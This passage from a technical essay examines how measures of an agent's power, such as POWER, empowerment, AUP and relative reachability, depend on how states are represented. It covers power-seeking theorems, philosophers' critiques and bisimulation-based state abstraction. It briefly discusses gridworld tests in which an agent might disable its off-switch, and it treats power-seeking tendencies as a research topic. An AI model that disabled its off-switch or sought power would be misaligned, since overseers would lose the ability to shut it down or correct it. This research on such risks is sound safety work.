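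One critic of the theorems argued that, in ordinary use, a claim holds for "most" reward priors if it has a probability above 1/2 under some broad, uninformative distribution over those priors, whereas the theorems count within each orbit. The critic added that the permutations ignore the structure of the decision process. At the fork, for instance, one permutation swaps the reward of the start, which the agent leaves after one step, with the reward of L, where it can stay for ever.

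The critic looked for a suitable distribution over reward priors and didn't find one. The space of all such priors has no counterpart to the uniform distribution on an interval. One candidate included only priors that are certain of a single reward function, with that function drawn uniformly, which made it equivalent to the ordinary uniform prior. Another was the Dirichlet process, which generates random distributions around a centre that the user picks. Averaging over them gives back the centre, which the critic had set to the uniform prior. The critic hoped that a better understanding of the structure of reward functions would help. But even a suitable distribution would be over rewards for a given list of n states, and adding a wallpaper would change n.

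### Agents that don't optimise

Turner and Tadepalli's later paper drops the assumption that agents behave optimally. It covers any decision procedure with a setting θ that someone can change, such as a reward function or a list of feature weights. Such a procedure is *retargetable* from A to B by a factor of n if n permutations meet three conditions.

1. Whenever a setting makes the agent favour A, each of the n permutations turns it into a setting that makes the agent favour B.
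2. The permuted settings are among those the modeller allows.
3. The permuted settings are all different, even when they come from different starting settings.

Every setting that leads to A then has n partners of its own that lead to B, so in each orbit at least n times as many settings lead to B as lead to A. Unlike the original theorems, this argument doesn't require the set of allowed goals to include every permutation. But the modeller still has to check that the permutations it uses produce goals somebody might really specify.

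Turner and Tadepalli apply the result to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five first moves: up, down, left, right and jump. If rewards are assigned to first moves and the agent picks the most rewarding one, four times as many permutations of the rewards lead it to choose another move as lead it to choose down. But if rewards are assigned to later outcomes, and the agent dies unless it presses down, most permutations favour staying alive, so the agent should press down. Permuting rewards over moves and permuting them over outcomes therefore give opposite predictions about whether the agent will press down.

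They also consider rewards on the screen the agent sees after 1,000 steps. Far more of these screens require leaving the first room than staying in it, partly because different scores and inventories count as different screens. The factor n is the ratio of the first number of screens to the second, rounded down. Cropping the score and inventory out of the screen might change this ratio.

In another version, the reward is a weighted sum of the keys, swords, torches and amulets that the agent holds at the end. There are only 24 ways to permute four weights, however many screens the game has. In the first room the agent can get a key, and by exploring three more rooms it can also get a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if an agent stays for the key, swapping the weights of the key and the sword would make it leave. If the weights are positive, a perfect planner would leave without the swap,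 because holding both items is always better than holding only a key.

The training method also matters. DQN, an early deep learning method for Atari games, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of item weights could retarget it to the other rooms. Go-Explore, a later method, explores well enough that the weights would probably make a difference. For DQN, counting goals predicts the wrong behaviour even with well-chosen features.

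### Does AUP need a special list of states?

Turner has argued that AUP avoids much of this trouble. Relative reachability needs a way to represent states of the world, a measure of how different they are, and weights for how much each one matters. The version of AUP that Turner proposed for the real world needs only a set of utility functions over histories of actions and observations, and a model that predicts observations.

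Turner illustrated the difference with a choice between rotating a distant, permanently inaccessible shell of the universe by 180 degrees and ruining the Earth, apart from what the person choosing needs to survive. After the rotation, no former state of the universe is reachable, so relative reachability gives it the maximum penalty. But ruining the Earth affects people's ability to get what they want, while the rotation hardly does. Another participant in the discussion replied that relative reachability would also ignore the shell if it used features that leave the shell out.

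Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, suggested a way to make the claim precise. Under her definition, a penalty is representation-invariant if it is the same under every representation that separates any two situations with different true rewards. The definition has to exclude coarser representations, because treating the whole world as one state would make every penalty zero.

Krakovna's example was a vase that could be green or blue. Suppose the agent can repaint an intact vase in any of k colours, or break it permanently. The table shows the penalty per step for breaking it, with a discount rate close to 1 and random rewards between 0 and 1.

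| Penalty | 1 colour | 2 colours | 8 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, one reward of 1 for an intact vase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AUP, a random reward for each state | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Relative reachability of each state | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Relative reachability of "intact" and "broken" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both methods are invariant when they use the groups "intact" and "broken", but not when they use the separate colours. Krakovna concluded that both methods are invariant only if designers define them on the coarsest representation that still captures the true reward. To find that representation, designers have to know which differences matter to the true reward, but AUP is meant for cases where they can't write that reward down.

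The gridworld experiments don't settle the dispute. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 in five small environments. The possible side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. An agent scored 1 for completing its task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, although it never observed that penalty. The main version learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, and its results were averaged over 50 trials.

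This version failed the off-switch test because of the comparison its penalty used, not because of its representation. The penalty compared disabling the switch with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it. For an auxiliary reward of 1 per step while switched on, the penalty was only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250.

Each auxiliary reward gave every state its own random number, so these AUP agents used a particular list of states. The relative reachability agents used the same list, with one auxiliary reward for reaching each state. AUP compared favourably with relative reachability, but the comparison can't show that AUP depends less on the representation, because Turner and colleagues didn't vary the representation. The list also suited the task. Its states described the positions of a few objects and left out irrelevant details such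 as wallpaper. They also left out the time step, which would have made earlier states unreachable every time the agent acted.

Follow-up work used SafeLife, a game with larger and more complicated grids. Giving each state an independent reward was no longer practical, so the researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an observation and tries to reconstruct it. They compressed each observation to a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. Turner told AXRP that one such reward was enough for good performance, and that the AUP agent sometimes did better at the original task than an agent without the penalty.

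This is better evidence that AUP can work without a hand-made list of states. But the encoder supplies its own representation, which keeps whatever helps most in reconstructing observations and could leave out a small, fragile object that people care about. The success of one learned reward in SafeLife doesn't show that another encoder, or the same encoder in another environment, would protect the right things.

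In the same interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether AUP needs roughly the right space of rewards. In a room full of air, people might care about side effects on temperature and pressure, but not on the position of every molecule. Turner said that the auxiliary goals should have the same format as a useful task reward, which would probably group the world into objects and features. Filan suggested that designers therefore have to supply the kinds of variables that rewards should describe, and Turner agreed. Designers still have to choose a representation, even though they don't need to know the correct goal.

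By then Turner had become less hopeful about using side-effect penalties to control very capable AI systems. More recent proposals, such as Heitzig and Potham's, measure the power of the people around an AI system instead, so the goals to choose are human goals.

### Philosophers' priors over desires

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what an agent with unknown desires would tend to do. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If helping her has the highest moral value, three-quarters of the permutations of values among the four acts give that value to one of the other acts. Listing ten ways of mugging her instead of one would raise the share to 12/13. Thorstad argues that the number of immoral acts on the list doesn't make an agent with even moderate moral understanding likely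 to choose one.

Thorstad also asks what we can learn about a real agent from the permutations. An agent that is uncertain about its rewards already takes that uncertainty into account, so the permutations don't affect what it will do. They would matter if designers could easily have produced one of the permuted rewards by mistake, but that claim about designers needs its own evidence.

Gallow describes desires as numbers attached to possible worlds, which are complete ways things could turn out. Gallow assumes that these numbers are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. Under these assumptions, any two acts are equally likely to be the better one. This result doesn't depend on how finely we divide the worlds.

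With three or more acts, the division does matter. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by

‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. If desires follow a normal distribution, an act with a higher ‖P‖ is more likely to be the best one. An act that leads to one world for certain has a ‖P‖ of 1. If we split that world into two equally likely wallpapers, ‖P‖ falls to 0.71, although the agent's control over everything else is the same. There is a limit to how much this can matter, because Gallow proves that each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best. For three acts the limit is 25%, which is the value that the earlier example with three doors approached as the number of random wallpapers grew.

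One reader objected to the independence assumption because an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly, and argued that the only non-arbitrary prior is the one that actual training produces. Replying to comments on a draft, Gallow agreed that the probability distribution over desires was the place to object, but asked critics which distribution they would use instead. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who says that most goals lead to power-seeking. They could, for example, give simpler goals more weight or fix a particular family of goals in advance.

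Tarsney doesn't assume independence but still treats every outcome on a fixed list alike, and proves that even then no complete ranking of options by power can always predict which of two options a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes and two options, a veto and a boost. The veto lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. The boost lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with any outcome except one prefers the veto, which gives it a satisfactory outcome with probability 1 instead of 4/5. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it that outcome with probability 3/5 instead of 1/2.

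The way we list outcomes affects how easy an agent seems to satisfy. If the list is "broken", "intact and green" and "intact and blue", an agent that wants an intact vase is satisfied by two of the three outcomes. If the list is "intact", "broken on the floor" and "broken in the bin", the same agent is satisfied by only one. Tarsney concludes that a measure of power can't both rank every pair of situations and predict behaviour unless it uses information about the process that produces the agents' goals.

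## Reducing a model to its smallest equivalent form

A modeller first decides which differences between states a goal can depend on, and records them by giving each state a *label*, which can be an observation, a feature or a reward. An algorithm can then work out which states are copies of each other. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, build their models this way, from a transition rule and a map that gives each state an observation.

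Labels alone don't show which states to merge, because two places that look the same can lead to different futures. A *bisimulation* is a grouping of states that takes both into account. Two states may share a group only if

1. they have the same label, and
2. for every action, they have the same probability of moving to each group.

The idea comes from the theory of concurrent programs. Givan, Dean and Greig brought it to MDPs in 2003, using rewards as the labels. They compared several notions of equivalence and judged this one the most appropriate, according to *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004).

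### Finding the groups

The second condition depends on the groups we are trying to find, so we can't check it state by state. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) solves this by starting with groups that are too large and splitting them only when necessary. The algorithm accepts any starting partition, so we can begin by grouping states according to any labels.

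Consider a building with six states. The label records only whether a place is lit.

| State | Label | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | dark | west landing | east landing |
| West landing | dark | blue workshop | cupboard |
| East landing | dark | green workshop | cupboard |
| Blue workshop | lit | stay | stay |
| Green workshop | lit | stay | stay |
| Cupboard | dark | stay | stay |

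1. Group the states by label. The two workshops form one group, and the start, the landings and the cupboard form another.
2. For each action, compare where the members of a group go. Going left from either landing leads to the lit group, but going left from the start or the cupboard doesn't. Split the dark group into the two landings, and the start with the cupboard.
3. Compare again, using the new groups. Going left from the start leads to the landings, while the cupboard leads nowhere, so the start and the cupboard separate.
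4. Compare once more. From either landing, left leads to the workshops and right to the cupboard. Nothing splits, so the algorithm stops.

The algorithm has reduced the six states to four: start, landing, workshop and cupboard. No coarser grouping would work, because the algorithm separates two states only when they have different labels or different chances of reaching a group that is already separate. The running time grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the cube of the number of states.

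If the labels also included the wallpaper, the workshops would start in different groups, the landings that lead to them would separate next, and no states would merge. If all six states had the same label, they would all merge.

### Renaming actions state by state

Bisimulation compares actions by name, so it misses some symmetries. In *Approximate Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto describe a square grid with a goal in the north-east corner. Cells A and B are mirror images across the diagonal through the goal. Moving east from A has the same effect as moving north from B, since each brings the agent one step closer to the goal. Bisimulation can't shrink this grid, because "east" does different things in the two cells.

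Their *MDP homomorphism* can. It consists of a map f from states to merged states and, for each state s, a map g_s that renames the actions available there. The smaller model must satisfy

P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(t)) = Σ P(s, a, u), summed over all states u that merge with t,

R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a).

The first equation requires the reduced model to have the same chances of moving to each group as the full model, and the second requires the same rewards. Folding a five-by-five grid along its diagonal leaves 15 of the 25 cells. An optimal policy for the folded grid is also optimal for the full grid once the agent translates each action back.

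Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives walking as an example. "Advance the free leg" means "move the right leg" when the left is planted, and "move the left leg" when the right is planted. A model that merges the two situations needs a single name for the two commands.

Folding the grid also assumes that no goal distinguishes A from B. If some people want to be in the northern half and others in the southern half, the labels must differ between the two halves, so the halves stay separate.

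### Which scores survive the reduction

The table compares the building's scores before and after the reduction. The POWER scores use a discount rate close to 1. In the middle column, the model still has six states, but the states in each group share one random reward and one sensor reading, and count as one destination.

| Score at the start | Six states, scored separately | Six states, scored by group | Reduced model |
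|---|---|---|---|
| Places within reach | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Relative reachability penalty for ending up in the cupboard | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two-step empowerment | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| POWER | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Merging the states in each group leaves POWER unchanged if rewards are equal within groups. The proof is by induction on the number of steps the agent has left. With none left, every state has value 0. Suppose that with n steps left, all states in a group have the same value. With n + 1 steps left, the value of an action is the present reward plus the discounted average of the later values, and that average depends only on the chances of moving to each group. These chances are the same for every state in a group, so each action has the same value in all of them, and so does the best action. As n grows without limit, these values approach the ordinary optimal value. The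 argument holds for each such reward function and therefore for their average. It also applies to the AUP penalty if the auxiliary rewards are equal within groups.

The reduction preserves reachability for the same reason, treating entry into the target group as the only rewarded event. Both results extend to homomorphisms, because choosing the best action doesn't depend on what the actions are called.

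Two bisimilar states give the same probabilities for the labels that follow any action sequence. The channel from action sequences to labels therefore has the same capacity in both states, so their empowerment over fixed action sequences is equal. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) calls states with matching probabilities of this kind *trace equivalent* and compares trace equivalence with bisimulation.

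The labels must still distinguish states that count as different outcomes. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* separates two reasons for treating states alike: they offer the same future, or the agent reaches them in the same ways. For example, suppose chance decides whether a door is locked or open when the agent arrives beside it. The agent reaches both situations by the same actions, but can do more if the door is open. Conversely, L and R at the fork offer the same future, but the agent reaches them by different actions. In a small environment with two such states, forcing them to share an outcome code cut empowerment from 0.69 nats (1 bit) to 0.

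### Two landings with swapped buttons

Homomorphisms don't always preserve the empowerment of fixed action sequences. In the earlier example, an agent arrives at random on one of two landings, x and y. On x, the red button opens the door to L and the blue button opens the door to R. On y, the buttons are swapped.

If the agent must choose its action sequence before arriving, its empowerment is 0 bits. Bisimulation preserves this score because it doesn't merge x and y.

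A homomorphism merges landings x and y into one landing with two actions, "open the door to L" and "open the door to R". In this smaller model the agent can fix its sequence of actions in advance and still choose its room, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. The extra bit comes from renaming the actions. "Open the door to L" stands for pressing red on x and blue on y, so the agent has to see which landing it is on to carry it out.

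| Score before arriving | Two landings | Merged landing |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, action sequence fixed in advance | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment, agent sees the landing before pressing | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| POWER, γ close to 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the agent sees the state before acting, both models give the same empowerment. Any rule for the merged landing translates into a rule for x and y with the same chances of ending in L and R. The reverse is also true, though the rule in the merged model may need to choose at random. The two models therefore offer the same set of outcomes and have the same capacity. Ji and colleagues define potential empowerment over policies instead of fixed action sequences. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* proves a related result that if two states differ only in which button does what, policies that maximise empowerment take the matching action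 in each. A skill such as "jump" therefore still produces a jump after the jump and crouch buttons are swapped.

Trace equivalence is too coarse for this version of empowerment. Suppose a different landing has two buttons that each open either door at random. If the labels don't distinguish the landings, fixed sequences of button presses give the same probabilities there as in the building with swapped buttons. But an agent that sees where it is has 1 bit of empowerment in the swapped building and 0 on the random landing.

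The modeller therefore has to know what the agent can see. If the agent can't tell the landings apart, by sight or in any other way, 0 bits is correct, and the model with the merged landing includes an ability the agent doesn't have.

### Preserving one task is not enough

Bisimulation preserves a lot, and a designer with a single task may want a smaller model. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared five kinds of abstraction, which Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise. Merged states must agree on one of the following:

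- the rewards and the chances of moving to each group, as in bisimulation
- the value of every action under every policy
- the value of every action under optimal behaviour
- the best action and its value
- the best action alone

Planning in the merged model gives an optimal policy for the original in every case except the last. Walsh and colleagues illustrate the failure with a grid world whose states record a colour, a counter and two coordinates. Preserving optimal values requires both coordinates and the colour, while preserving only the best action and its value requires just the two coordinates. One coordinate is enough to identify the best action, but an agent that plans with only that coordinate can end up with a suboptimal policy.

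An abstraction that preserves an optimal policy for one task may not preserve a measure that averages over tasks, such as POWER. Suppose hallway A has one door to the street and another to a workshop, while both doors in hallway B lead to the street. The agent can't come back from either place. If the only task is to reach the street, the first door is the best choice in both hallways and has the same value, so an abstraction that preserves the best action and its value may merge the hallways. But if the rewards for the street and the workshop are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, A has a POWER of 2/3 and B has a POWER of 1/2.

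Bisimulation doesn't help if the labels come from one task's reward. In an example by Ferns and colleagues, four states all become equivalent when the only reward is set to zero. The labels have to include everything that any goal in the reward prior can depend on.

Walsh and colleagues propose combining tasks cautiously, by keeping a feature if any sampled task needs it. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* instead develops abstractions with guarantees that hold over a distribution of tasks. Such guarantees suit POWER because it is an average over reward functions, so rare failures hardly affect it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a merge preserves all values for 98% of reward functions, it can't change POWER by more than 0.02. But if a designer cares about a goal in the other 2%, this bound doesn't limit the error in that goal's values.

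### False routes after a bad merge

When merged states are not equivalent, the smaller model can contain routes that don't exist. Suppose an agent in a yard can walk or wait. Walking takes it into a dead-end alley, where walking again leaves it where it is. A second alley leads to the street, but the agent can't get into that alley from the yard. Once on the street, the agent can't leave. If the two alleys are merged, the smaller model can contain a route from the yard to the street, although the agent can't actually get there from the yard.

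A modeller merges the two alleys and averages their dynamics with equal weights. Walking in "the alley" now leads to the street half the time, so an agent that keeps walking is certain to reach it eventually. In the table, the sensor shows only "yard", "alley" or "street", each of these three readings has one random reward, and POWER uses a discount rate close to 1.

| Score in the yard | Four states | Alleys merged |
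|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of reaching the street | 0 | 1 |
| Two-step empowerment | 1 bit | 1.17 bits |
| Ten-step empowerment | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| POWER | 0.67 | 0.75 |

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, under which merging sensor readings can never raise empowerment. That result assumes that the dynamics stay the same and only the final reading becomes coarser. Here the merge changes the dynamics, because at every step the model discards the information about which alley the agent is in.

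A false route also makes damage look smaller than it is. If a gate is added from the yard to the alley that leads to the street, the agent can reach everything from the yard. If it walks into the dead end instead, it can no longer reach the yard or the street, and relative reachability over the three groups gives a penalty of 2/3. In the merged model the street still seems reachable, so the penalty is only 1/3.

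Merging states can also make empowerment look too low. An agent in the alley that leads to the street has a one-step empowerment of 1 bit, but the merged model gives it 0.32 bits. Averaging landings x and y without renaming their buttons causes a larger error, reducing one-step empowerment on either landing from 1 bit to 0.

The weights in the average also matter. Ravindran and Barto recommend weighting each state by how often the agent meets it. An agent that starts in the original yard only meets the dead end, so the dead end gets a weight of 1 and the false route disappears. But the same model is wrong for an agent that starts in the other alley. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) points out that an agent generally can't compute the averaged model, because it doesn't know the weights.

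*Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* takes a more cautious approach, in which a merge defines a family of models instead of a single one. In the original yard, walking from "the alley" could then lead to the street with any probability from 0 to 1, and two-step empowerment lies between 1 and 1.58 bits. Ravindran and Barto find the bounds from such families very loose, but here the wide range at least shows the modeller that the alleys differ.

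### Measuring how nearly equivalent two states are

Bisimulation requires probabilities to match exactly, and estimated probabilities almost never do. If one landing's floor makes the agent slip 10% of the time and another's 10.1%, the landings stay separate. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance, the *bisimulation metric*:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [(1 − γ) |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a))].

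Here W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, one computes it by starting with all distances at 0 and applying the formula repeatedly. After n rounds the error is at most γⁿ, so at γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to bring the error below 0.01. The distance is 0 exactly when two states are bisimilar.

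Ferns and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1,

(1 − γ) |V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

POWER subtracts the state's own reward and divides by γ, so if two states always have the same reward, their POWER differs by at most the average of d(s, t)/γ over the reward prior.

Suppose both landings have a door to L and a door to R, and the agent slips through the wrong door 10% of the time on one landing and 20% on the other. To turn one distribution into the other, 10% of the probability must move between L and R. The distance between these end states is |r(L) − r(R)|, which averages 1/3 for independent uniform rewards, so the bound is 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.033. The POWER scores are 0.633 and 0.600, which differ by 0.033, so the bound is exact here.

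The bound doesn't apply to empowerment, which can change much faster. The same two landings have 0.53 and 0.28 bits of empowerment. POWER is only 0.003 lower on a floor where the agent slips 1% of the time than on one where it never slips, but empowerment is 0.08 bits lower.

Merging nearby states is riskier than comparing them, because the errors can build up over time. Suppose we merge all states within distance ε of a chosen state. Ferns and colleagues' simple bound on the resulting error in value, expressed per step, is 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.9 but 2 at γ = 0.99, which is useless because values per step can't exceed 1. They also prove a tighter bound, but in their tests on a five-by-five grid it also became looser as γ rose.

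*What Information Buys in Active Inference* bounds the value an agent can lose over H steps by H η_R + ½ H² η_P, where η_R and η_P measure how far the merged model departs from the original in rewards and transitions. No bound of this kind can be better by more than a constant factor, so the growth with H isn't only a feature of the proof. If a merge creates a false route that gives the agent a 1% chance per step of passing through a closed gate, the agent has a 95% chance of getting through within 300 steps. POWER calculations with γ close to 1 are therefore especially sensitive to small merging errors.

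The smallest approximate model may also not be unique. If three landings have slip rates of 10%, 20% and 30% and the tolerance is 10 percentage points, the 20% landing can merge with either of the others, but all three can't merge. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) prove in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest model within a given tolerance is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Checking whether two models are exactly equivalent is much easier.

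Like bisimulation, the metric compares actions by name, so it puts the landings with swapped buttons far apart. Rosas uses a version that compares each action with its best match in the other state, which gives those landings a distance of 0. This version suits POWER, but for empowerment over fixed action sequences it would repeat the error caused by merging the landings.

### Abstractions that programs learn

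In large environments, researchers train a neural network to give each state a code, so that the distances between codes approximate the bisimulation metric. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual variant, which compares what happens under one fixed policy. This variant is easier to learn but a poor basis for a power score. If the policy always takes the first door, the two hallways with different POWER have a distance of 0, because the policy never uses A's second option.

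*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that this variant misses some differences between states, and proposes comparing state-action pairs instead. *SAVGO* (2026) lists reports of training failures in which codes collapse together or grow without limit, or in which transitions missing from the data distort distances. If all the codes collapsed to a single point and a modeller used them as sensor readings, empowerment would be 0 everywhere.

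*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* presents a method that learns codes by maximising empowerment, without a reward function. When random noise was added to the observations in a maze, a simulated walking robot and a simulated kitchen, the codes varied at least about a thousand times more with the parts of the state that mattered for control than with the noise. The paper proves that the codes keep all those parts under certain conditions, including that the parts have deterministic dynamics. Such a method would remove wallpaper picked at random but not wallpaper the agent can choose, so it doesn't solve the problem of free copies.

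*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from recorded data, using distributions over learned codes with a fixed spread. The encoder then determines which outcomes count as different, as the grid or the noise level would, because two outcomes with nearly the same code add almost nothing to the score. A modeller could test how much the encoder matters by retraining it and checking whether the ranking of states holds. A different training objective is also worth trying, because *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) finds that the objective affects which differences a network ignores.

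One recent method adjusts the model's level of detail as the agent learns. Rosas proves that the error in value is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of a learning error, which more practice can reduce, and an abstraction error, which only a finer model can reduce. The method therefore starts with a coarse model and refines it once the learning error is smaller than the abstraction error. It worked well in small test environments, but each test involved only one task, whereas POWER would need a model fine enough for the whole reward prior.

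*What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how people choose a level of detail. Seventy participants worked out the rules linking a set of flasks, and could view the results at coarse, medium or fine resolution. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose medium 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and those who used medium more often tended to achieve more goals. A form of empowerment predicted these choices best. Its inputs are edits to a person's model, and its outputs are the goals that the edited model lets them achieve. Models that let a person achieve the same goals count as the same output, even if their states differ. The score depends on which goals the experimenters test, just as a reduced model depends on its labels.

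## Which invariances to require, and what no measure on bare states can satisfy

If states have labels, a modeller can use them to merge equivalent states before computing a score. Many models have only states, actions and transitions, and their users need to know which changes of representation should be allowed to affect a score. An *invariance* is a requirement that a score stay the same under a given kind of change. Seven invariances are worth considering, and there is an objection to each.

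A measure should ignore the names of states, because renaming a state doesn't change what an agent can do. But anything defined on the states, such as a reward prior, has to be relabeled with them. Turner and colleagues point out that a reward prior concentrated on a single dead end gives that dead end the highest possible POWER. If the dead end swaps names with another state and the prior still rewards the old name, the scores change.

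Renaming actions is also harmless if the new names apply throughout the model, but not if the names change only in some states and the agent must choose its actions in advance, as in the example of the two landings with swapped buttons.

Duplicating an action, for example by adding a second button for the same door, does not let the agent reach any new states. Duplicates don't change POWER, because Turner and colleagues compute it from a set of *visit distributions*, each recording how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. Policies that differ only in which of the two buttons they press have the same visit distribution, which the set contains only once. The argument against requiring measures to be unaffected by duplicates is that extra buttons can confuse a person who makes mistakes.

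Random copies don't change the agent's control over anything else, but an agent that wants a blue room can no longer be sure of getting one. Even empowerment can change if the agent can have the colour redrawn. Suppose an agent in the blue room can stay, or step out and return to a room whose colour chance picks again. Only staying guarantees blue, so the colour carries some information about what the agent did. This raises two-step empowerment in that room from 1 bit to 1.17 bits.

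A measure could ignore free copies, such as states that differ only in the colour of the wallpaper, because hardly anyone cares about the difference. But a decorator who can pick the colour has a real choice, which is a reason to count them.

Requiring a measure to stay the same when equivalent states are merged covers both kinds of copy and lets the modeller use the smallest model. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), which studies whether an agent that avoids seeking power in one setting still does so in a similar one, begins a proof by merging all bisimilar states. Its models have rewards, which serve as labels. But exact merging is unstable, as *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) warns, so a score that counts groups of equivalent states can jump when an estimate changes only slightly.

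Finally, the passage of time gives an agent no new ability, which is a reason to ignore a clock unless some goals have deadlines.

The table gives verdicts for the fork, with each measure in its standard form. Empowerment uses a full-state sensor, POWER and AUP use a separate random reward for every state, and relative reachability uses equal weights. In the last row, states that differ only in wallpaper or clock time share one sensor reading, one reward and one weight.

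| Measure | Renaming states | Renaming actions | Duplicate actions | Random copies | Free copies | Merging equivalent states | Adding a clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of reachable states | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Empowerment | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| POWER | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
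| AUP penalty | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Any of these, scored by labelled group | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Why transitions cannot tell a copy from a choice

Only the version with labels ignores free copies, and a better formula would not remove the need for labels. Suppose a corridor has two doors that open into the same room, where the agent then stays. The agent has two actions but only one destination, so the start has an empowerment of 0 bits and a POWER of 1/2. Splitting the room into two free copies, one behind each door, gives a diagram with a start, two actions and two dead ends, which is the fork without its letters. A measure that ignores free copies without using labels must therefore give the fork the same score as the corridor, so the choice between L and R adds nothing to the score.

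A rule for finding copies has the same problem. The obvious rule treats two rooms as copies if whatever the agent does next has the same result in both. This merges the blue and green rooms, but it also merges L and R, since both are dead ends. We can't exempt L, because once there are two right-hand rooms, the fork has three doors leading to three dead ends, and nothing in the transitions distinguishes the pair "blue and green" from the pair "L and blue".

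The argument extends to every model without labels.

1. Take any unlabelled model that offers the same actions in every state, and put all its states into one group.
2. This grouping is a bisimulation, because the states have no labels that could differ and every action leads into the only group with probability 1.
3. The model therefore maps onto a model with a single state, where every action leads back to that state.
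4. If a measure is unchanged by all such maps, every state in the original model has the score of that single state. The single-state model is the same for every model with those actions, so a locked cell and a palace with open gates get the same score.

When the available actions differ between states, as legal moves do in chess, the list of available actions works as a label under bisimulation. It no longer works as a label under MDP homomorphisms, which *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) defines with a separate action map for each state. If these maps may send several actions to one, every unlabelled model still reduces to a single state with a single action.

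The argument doesn't rule out weaker requirements. Empowerment with a full-state sensor uses no labels, yet at the fork it is unaffected by renaming, duplicate actions, random copies and clocks, without giving every state the same score. Random copies can be detected from the transitions because blue and green appear in the same proportions whatever the agent does. Free copies can't be detected this way, because the agent can choose between them just as it can choose between L and R.

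A modeller therefore has to ask for less, accept that copies count, or add labels.

### Asking only that names not matter

Invariance to pure renaming is easy to satisfy. Turner calls two states *similar* if some renaming of the whole model maps one to the other and preserves the transitions. Similar states have equal POWER when rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. Swapping L and R is such a renaming, so they have equal POWER, 1/2 each. The start keeps its POWER of 2/3 because L and R are still two separate destinations despite their equal POWER.

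The drawback is that details such as wallpaper also affect the score. Two modellers can compare their scores only if they used the same rule to list the states.

Economists who study freedom of choice found that very little is left to measure once names don't matter. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ranked menus of options by how much freedom they offer, using three axioms:

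- Any two menus with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more.

Together, the axioms make the ranking depend only on the number of options, though each sounds reasonable on its own. For example, {train} and {blue car} tie by the first axiom. By the third, they still tie after a red car is added to both, so a choice between a train and a red car offers no more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. In a deterministic world, empowerment with a full-state sensor is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so it ranks states by the same rule.

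Cote (2021) says in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that Pattanaik and Xu considered the result absurd and later rejected some of their conditions. Cote regards the first axiom as beyond doubt, since people with no choice are equally unfree. The third is then the natural one to give up, because a red car adds less freedom to a menu that already has a blue one. But applying this correction requires knowing which options are alike, and a bare list doesn't contain that information.

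### Counting every copy as an option

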